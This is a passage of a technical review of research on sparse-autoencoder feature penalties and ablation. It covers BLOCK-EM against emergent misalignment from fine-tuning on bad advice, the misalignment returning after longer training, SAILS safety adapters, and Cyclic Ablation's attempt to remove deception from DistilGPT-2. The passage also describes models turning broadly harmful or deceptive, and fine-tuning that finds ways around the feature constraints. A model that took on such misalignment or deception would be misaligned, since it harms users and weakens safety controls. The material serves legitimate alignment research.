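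Six of the seven narrow training sets contained bad advice about money, health, careers, law, education or cars, and the seventh contained code with security holes. Each set had 5,900 examples. The unusual aim was for the model to learn to give bad advice on the subject it was trained on without becoming harmful on others. Two language models judged its answers to 29 general prompts that the team had not used to select features.

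Ordinary training on the financial advice made 40% of these answers misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The penalty lowered this to 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. The team also reused the 20 features from the financial experiment on other subjects. Averaged over six domains with λ at 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Compared with ordinary training, incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and the model gave the intended bad advice about 4% less often.

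A larger set of 42 features apparently did even better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Misalignment falls by between 95% and 98%, and the intended bad advice becomes either 25% or 40% more common.

Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control because most random features are inactive. A better control penalised the 20 features with the largest changes in activation, chosen without steering tests. This reduced misalignment only partially, so the steering tests helped to find the right features. The penalty was also much less effective when the signs of some features were swapped, so that it pushed them the wrong way.

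No single feature seems to have been responsible. Misalignment fell sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but penalising only the three features added just before the drop had little effect. The team also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using separate SAEs and repeating the feature selection for each model.

A version with features from layer 32, the last layer, performed much worse. The layer may not be the only cause, because the SAE for that layer came from Llama Scope, which was trained on the base model and not on the chat version.

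### Why the penalty needs trainable lower layers

With every layer up to L frozen, z always equals z₀, so the penalty is always zero.

A different target would not help. Suppose a researcher penalised any activation above zero, so that the penalty was z². For a weight θ, the gradient would be

2z × (change in z per unit change in θ).

If θ belongs to a layer above L, the second factor is zero, so training θ cannot reduce the penalty. A penalty on features at L therefore requires trainable weights at or below L.

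Concept ablation can work even if all the lower layers are frozen, because removing a direction at the output of layer L still changes what the upper layers receive. Freezing the lower layers would even help in one respect, since the feature would keep responding to the same texts throughout training.

In reinforcement learning, a researcher could also subtract the feature's activation from the reward. With the lower layers frozen, this would work only by making answers with high activations less common, which corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation.

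Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried the reverse of training above L by freezing layers 21 to 32 and putting adapters only on the layers up to 20. The penalty affects only those lower layers, so when the upper layers are also trained, they can learn a way around it. With the upper layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% as λ increased, and the share of incoherent answers stayed close to what it was without the penalty. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

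Training only the lower 20 layers with no penalty gave 38%, almost the same as the 40% from training all 32. So restricting the layers did almost nothing to prevent emergent misalignment in this model, and nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. These results do not show what would happen if only the upper 12 layers were trainable.

If the layers below a feature are frozen, the same texts activate it after training, which a researcher needs in order to measure the feature. Freezing the layers above it instead ensures that the same residual stream at L produces the same output, so the steering tests' findings about the feature's effect still hold for that stream. This may be more useful for controlling behaviour through the feature.

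### Misalignment after longer training

These results come from a single pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, although the penalty's value stayed close to zero throughout.

They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, the layers above 20 might have learned to work around the penalty, or the lower layers might have learned to produce the same behaviour through other directions at layer 20.

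Their evidence against the first is that the SAE still reconstructed layer 20 well. This is not strong evidence, since Morelli and colleagues' image model kept a low reconstruction error while losing a third of its original features. The evidence against the second is better, because misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32 were frozen, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it.

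Two results support the third explanation. At each token the misaligned model generated, the team replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's and ran the upper layers from there. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers, so the cause must lie at layer 20 or below. The team then repeated the feature selection on this model and found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer misalignment. These averaged 14% in the steering tests, compared with 24% for the original set. Training with a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout.

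Another possibility is that the original 20 features stay low on the training answers, which are about money, but rise when the model answers a question about power or violence. The near-zero penalty does not exclude this because it is calculated only on the training answers. Measuring the 20 features on the test prompts would show whether the model had replaced them.

A much simpler remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared had reached at least 90% of the final task performance. They concede that concept ablation balances safety and task performance better on the two models where it has been tried, but early stopping doesn't require an SAE.

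Early stopping may work less well on the kind of data that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data instead of code, stopping early avoided the unwanted change in 67% of cases. They suggest that misalignment is harder to separate from the task when the two are closer in meaning, and bad advice is closer to general harmfulness than insecure code is. *BLOCK-EM* compares its penalty on features with four other methods, including steering and a penalty on changes in the output probabilities, but not with early stopping. The penalty on features gave the best balance of the methods compared.

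### Starting an adapter from safety features

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILS, a method for training a base model to refuse harmful requests. SAILS uses SAE features only to set the adapter's starting point. The team ran SAEs over safe and unsafe responses and selected the features whose average activations differed most between the two. They reduced those features' decoder directions to a smaller set of perpendicular directions, scaled these by 0.1, and used them as the initial columns of the adapter's matrix B.

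In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero. Its columns are the only directions in which the adapter can change the output of a weight matrix. If they start along safety features, training begins by adjusting those features. In the main version, training can later move B away from those directions. The researcher can merge the adapter into the model as usual, so the SAE isn't needed after training.

The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that another language model judged safe. The chat version is the developer's own and had much more training.

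| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAILS | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

SAILS also did better than LoRA on a separate set of harmful instructions and against adversarial prompts, and its scores on general multiple-choice tests were at least as high.

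However, some of the "safe" answers are nonsense. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one SAILS model replied with a question about the user's favourite superhero and a statement that it did not understand. This is harmless, but a working assistant would have refused. Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted incoherent answers separately, which makes their safety scores easier to trust. Multiple-choice tests would not reveal this problem, because the model does not have to write anything.

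It is also unclear how much the features contributed. Wang and colleagues compared SAILS with adapters whose B started at zero, so the starting matrices differed in magnitude as well as direction. A better control would start B from random directions with the same magnitude. If that also raised the safety score, the improvement would have little to do with SAEs.

Their theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. They prove that if safety depends on r separate directions, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations captures only one of them, because it is a single vector. But ordinary LoRA does not use that vector, and a rank-16 adapter can learn 16 directions.

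The directions changed a good deal during training. The average angle between the starting and final directions of B was 41 degrees in the smaller Gemma model, 54 in the larger one and 44 in the Llama model. Unrelated sets of 16 directions in spaces this large would be nearly perpendicular, so the adapters kept some of their original orientation, but the labels of the starting features describe the finished adapters only loosely.

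The team reduced the angles to between 10 and 13 degrees by penalizing the part of the residual stream outside the safety directions. In the smaller Gemma model, this lowered the safe share from 96.8% to 95.2%. The penalty applies to almost everything in the residual stream, since there are only 16 safety directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Penalizing changes to B itself would be a more natural way to keep the adapter interpretable.

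SAILS also involves choosing layers. Wang and colleagues plotted SAE activations for safe and unsafe responses in Gemma-2-2B and found that the two groups overlapped in the lowest layers and separated clearly from about layer 15. They used layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Using all 26 layers reduced the share of safe responses to 92.4%, so leaving layers out helped. But layer 5 alone, where the groups overlapped, gave 95.4%, the same as layer 15 alone. How well the features separated the groups was therefore a poor guide to which layer worked.

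Training may not have been confined to the chosen layers. The paper lists adapters on one attention matrix per layer. At rank 16 in four layers, these would have about 280,000 weights, or 0.01% of Gemma-2-2B. The paper reports 0.24%, which matches adapters on all four attention matrices in all 26 layers. The share reported for the larger Gemma model also matches adapters in every layer. Either the percentages are wrong or the team trained far more of the model than the description suggests.

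### Why a removed behaviour can return

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 by repeatedly deleting SAE features. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements, and Kapelko trained SAEs on the MLP activations of two layers. In each cycle, Kapelko scored the features for deception, removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the model on the deceptive statements alone. The deception score fell after every removal but recovered during the fine-tuning that followed, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

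Kapelko concludes that deception is spread widely through the model and entangled with its general language ability, but the experiment only weakly supports this. The model was being trained to deceive in every cycle, so the return of deception shows that it could relearn the behaviour, which is much weaker evidence than if deception had returned without that training. Perplexity rose mainly during the same fine-tuning, and repeated training on 1,000 similar statements could raise it even if no features were removed. Kapelko suggests a control that removes random features, which would help separate the effects of feature removal from those of fine-tuning.

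The score is also unreliable. It divides a feature's highest activation on the deceptive statements by its average activation on the true ones. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one statement in a hundred in both sets, and 0 on the rest, it would score 5 / 0.05 = 100 despite having no connection with deception. Because the score comes from feature activations, it doesn't measure whether the model writes more falsehoods.

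Kapelko first tried blocking the same features in every cycle, but perplexity rose to as much as 120 after the first round of fine-tuning, apparently because the SAE no longer matched the model. Freezing the layers up to the SAE would have prevented that mismatch.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that controlling the chosen features does not always control the behaviour. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour can be restored while an SAE intervention is still active.

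The successes are still real. An incomplete set of features can be useful if training puts little pressure on the model to find a substitute. In Casademunt and colleagues' gender task, the intended rule fitted the training data as well as the unwanted one, so once the features were removed, the model could reach a low loss without relearning the unwanted rule. In Kapelko's experiment, by contrast, the model could reduce the loss only by learning to deceive again.

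*BLOCK-EM* falls between these cases. Giving bad financial advice does not require harmful answers to unrelated questions, and for one pass over the data, the penalty mostly prevented such answers while the model learned to give bad advice. But general harmfulness may make bad advice easier to produce. If so, further training would still reinforce any form of general harmfulness that the penalty missed. If this explanation is right, constraints on features should stay effective longest when the unwanted behaviour does not reduce the training loss. One could test this by mixing good advice on other subjects into the same training data, so that general harmfulness raises the loss, and checking whether misalignment still returns after several passes.
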